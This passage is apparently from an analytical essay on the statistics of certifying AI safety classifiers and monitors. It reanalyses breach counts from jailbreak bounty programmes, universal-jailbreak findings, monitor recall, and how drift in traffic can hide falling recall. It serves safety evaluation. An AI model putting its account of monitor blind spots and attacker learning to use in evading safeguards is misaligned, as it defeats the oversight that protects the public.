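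The increase of 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations amounts to about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the study, calls the increase not statistically significant. The published error bars treat the guarded and unguarded results as separate samples. If the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, for example, comparing the results this way would give a p-value of about 0.08.

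A paired test gives a very different result. Both systems seem to have received the same conversations, and adding a classifier can't turn a refusal into an answer. If the model's own replies stayed the same, all 19 changes were from answered to refused, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.000004. Replies do vary between runs, but the increase would still be significant unless about 33 conversations had changed from refused to answered. So the increase is very probably real.

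The increase in refusals is also small. With 19 extra refusals and none removed, the 95% upper bound on the increase is 0.56%, which meets a 1% limit on added refusals but not a 0.5% limit. This is an average, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions.

### Anthropic's 2026 study and its breach counts

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system in a month-long shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so if harmful queries were rare, the false-alarm rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%. Sampling error is unlikely to matter with a month of traffic.

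Anthropic's summary of the study, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the first system. The 0.05% may slightly overstate refusals of harmless queries, because some of the flags may have been correct. The 87% comes from a comparison with the 0.38 points from 2025, which was an increase per conversation, measured on different traffic and for a system that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged 0.073% in production, and the drop from that figure is about 32%.

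For the other error, they counted serious breaches, meaning attacks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions. The intervals in this table treat the number of breaches as a Poisson count, which assumes that each attempt has the same small, independent chance of success.

| System | Breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
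|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The final system's breach rate is less than a third of the older design's, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the two rates were equal, each of the 14 breaches would have had a 22% chance of falling on the final system, because it received 22% of the attempts. The chance that it would have had no more than one is

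0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

The p-value is one-sided. The data are compatible with a rate for the final system anywhere from close to zero to 1.8 times that of the older design. Without the one breach, the p-value would have been 0.04, so the conclusion depends on a single attacker's success. If the final system had also faced 695,000 attempts, and its true rate equaled the observed one, the difference would have had about an 86% chance of being significant.

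The attempts on different systems were not quite comparable either. Before testing the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward, gave the attackers sample questions with grading guides, and replaced four of the eight target questions. They also counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who weren't really attacking. This rule excludes more users when a system refuses less, which shrinks the denominator and raises the system's measured breach rate.

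### Why attempts are not independent draws

The main problem is that attackers learn, which larger counts would not fix. Someone whose first 500 attempts fail knows more on the next one. Once an attack works, the attacker can repeat it, so a success rate near zero can become high overnight. Attackers also share methods and try harder when the reward is larger.

Anthropic's public demonstration of its classifiers in February 2025 shows how misleading a run of failed attacks can be. Over seven days, the 339 participants who passed at least one of the eight levels had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. If the chats were spread evenly, those days included about 214,000 chats, which gives an upper bound of 1.4 full successes per 100,000 chats. Four participants then passed all eight levels in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

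If full successes had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. An obvious explanation is that the attackers learned as they went, though the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have helped.

Counting attackers is more defensible than counting attempts. None of the 183 active participants in the earlier programme found a universal jailbreak, so the 95% upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would find one with similar effort is 1.6%. This bound assumes that the participants worked separately, and it depends on who counts as an attacker. In the demonstration, four full successes are 1.2% of the 339 participants but 0.03% of all 13,960 people who tried it.

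### Sampling or search effort

There are good arguments both for and against the view that sampling can certify the error rate on harmful requests. Sampling works when the evaluator can specify which harmful requests the certificate covers. Most people who ask for something harmful are not skilled attackers, and a sample of their requests gives an error rate with a known margin.

OpenAI samples its live traffic to predict how often a new model will produce disallowed content. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes taking past conversations, having the new model rewrite the last reply, and grading the results automatically. OpenAI forecasts about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. This rate covers all replies, so it depends on both how often users ask for such content and how often the model provides it.

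Measuring such low rates takes very large samples. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, like the one OpenAI forecasts for sexual content, with 80% power at OpenAI's 10% significance level would take about 186,000 replies per model. Grading errors are also a problem, because a judge that wrongly flagged 0.01% of acceptable replies would more than double the apparent rate of harassment.

The case for measuring search effort is strongest for the rarest and worst harms. An attacker needs only one method that works and chooses it because it works, so a good benchmark score, which averages over other people's prompts, doesn't limit the risk. OpenAI expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of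 its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours.

But hours spent searching for attacks are hard to convert into a safety guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious breach of the final system in about 1,736 hours of attacks. If breaches are treated as random events in time, the 95% bound is at least 366 hours per breach on average, yet the successful attacker reported needing only 30. The figure also depends on the attackers' skill and access. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the two-stage system answer every target question in full detail, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

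Testing conditions can also make attacks easier than they are in practice. The institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and see its verdicts in real time, which ordinary attackers can't do. In Anthropic's demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out.

Recall measured on a sample can reasonably support a certificate covering ordinary misuse or a stated list of attacks. It can't certify resistance to people who will keep searching for new attacks, because their next attack doesn't come from the sampled population. One success would show that the system can be broken, but it might still be breakable after any number of failed attempts. For these attackers, an evaluator can therefore report only who searched, for how long, with what access, and what they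 found.

### From calibration to production

Flag rates on live traffic also show whether a threshold behaves as its developers intended. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and the single classifier to flag 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat. In production, the older design flagged 0.073% of traffic and the single classifier flagged 0.038%. The two-stage system flagged 0.036%, but its second stage had been set to flag 0.1% on its own, and requiring both stages to agree lowers the rate.

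Sampling error could explain part of these differences. If the calibration set had 10,000 conversations and a threshold flagged ten of them, the true flag rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The older design's 0.073% is within this range, and the single classifier's 0.038% is slightly below it.

Thresholds set on curated prompts can also produce too many false alarms on real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detectors that read a model's internal activity, aiming for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a set of curated instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, one detector, MTK, had a false-alarm rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%.

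Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered recall. On Llama-2, MTK's average recall over twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With the earlier thresholds, it had raised false alarms on 23.6% of ToxicChat prompts. At a target of 1% false alarms, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% recall on any model.

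Recall can also change abruptly near the threshold. For one attack family on Llama-2, MTK's recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. The smallest family had 19 prompts, so a recall of 14 out of 19 has a 95% interval from 49% to 91%.

A stable flag rate doesn't show that recall is stable. If one query in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor with 95% recall flags 0.05% of all queries, less than a fifth of its flags are correct. If recall fell to zero, the flag rate would drop only to about 0.04%, and a change in what harmless users ask could just as easily cause that drop. Recall could fall if queries get longer, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones. Developers therefore need to keep testing recall with fresh harmful prompts that match current traffic in length and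 format.

Production rates also cover only the traffic the monitor sees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flag rates from other traffic cannot show what happened there.

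### What recent system cards report

The system cards and outside tests from 2026 rarely report the figures needed for a joint certificate. OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity for its complete monitoring system, but gives no false-alarm rate or number of items alongside these figures. The number of items matters because five misses in 97 and 52 misses in 1,000 both give 94.8% recall, but only the larger test would certify recall above 90%. The test set also includes conversations that OpenAI's investigators had already found, so it may under-represent harm that nobody has noticed.

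Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Customers can use this comparison to know what to expect, but it doesn't include error rates, so readers can't tell whether any of these systems meets a limit on them.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* comes closer in design. It tests OpenAI's biology safeguards on benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. A capable model should answer the benign prompts and refuse the high-risk ones. The best systems on this test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. To issue a certificate, an evaluator would also need the number of prompts of each kind and the share of benign prompts that the system refused.
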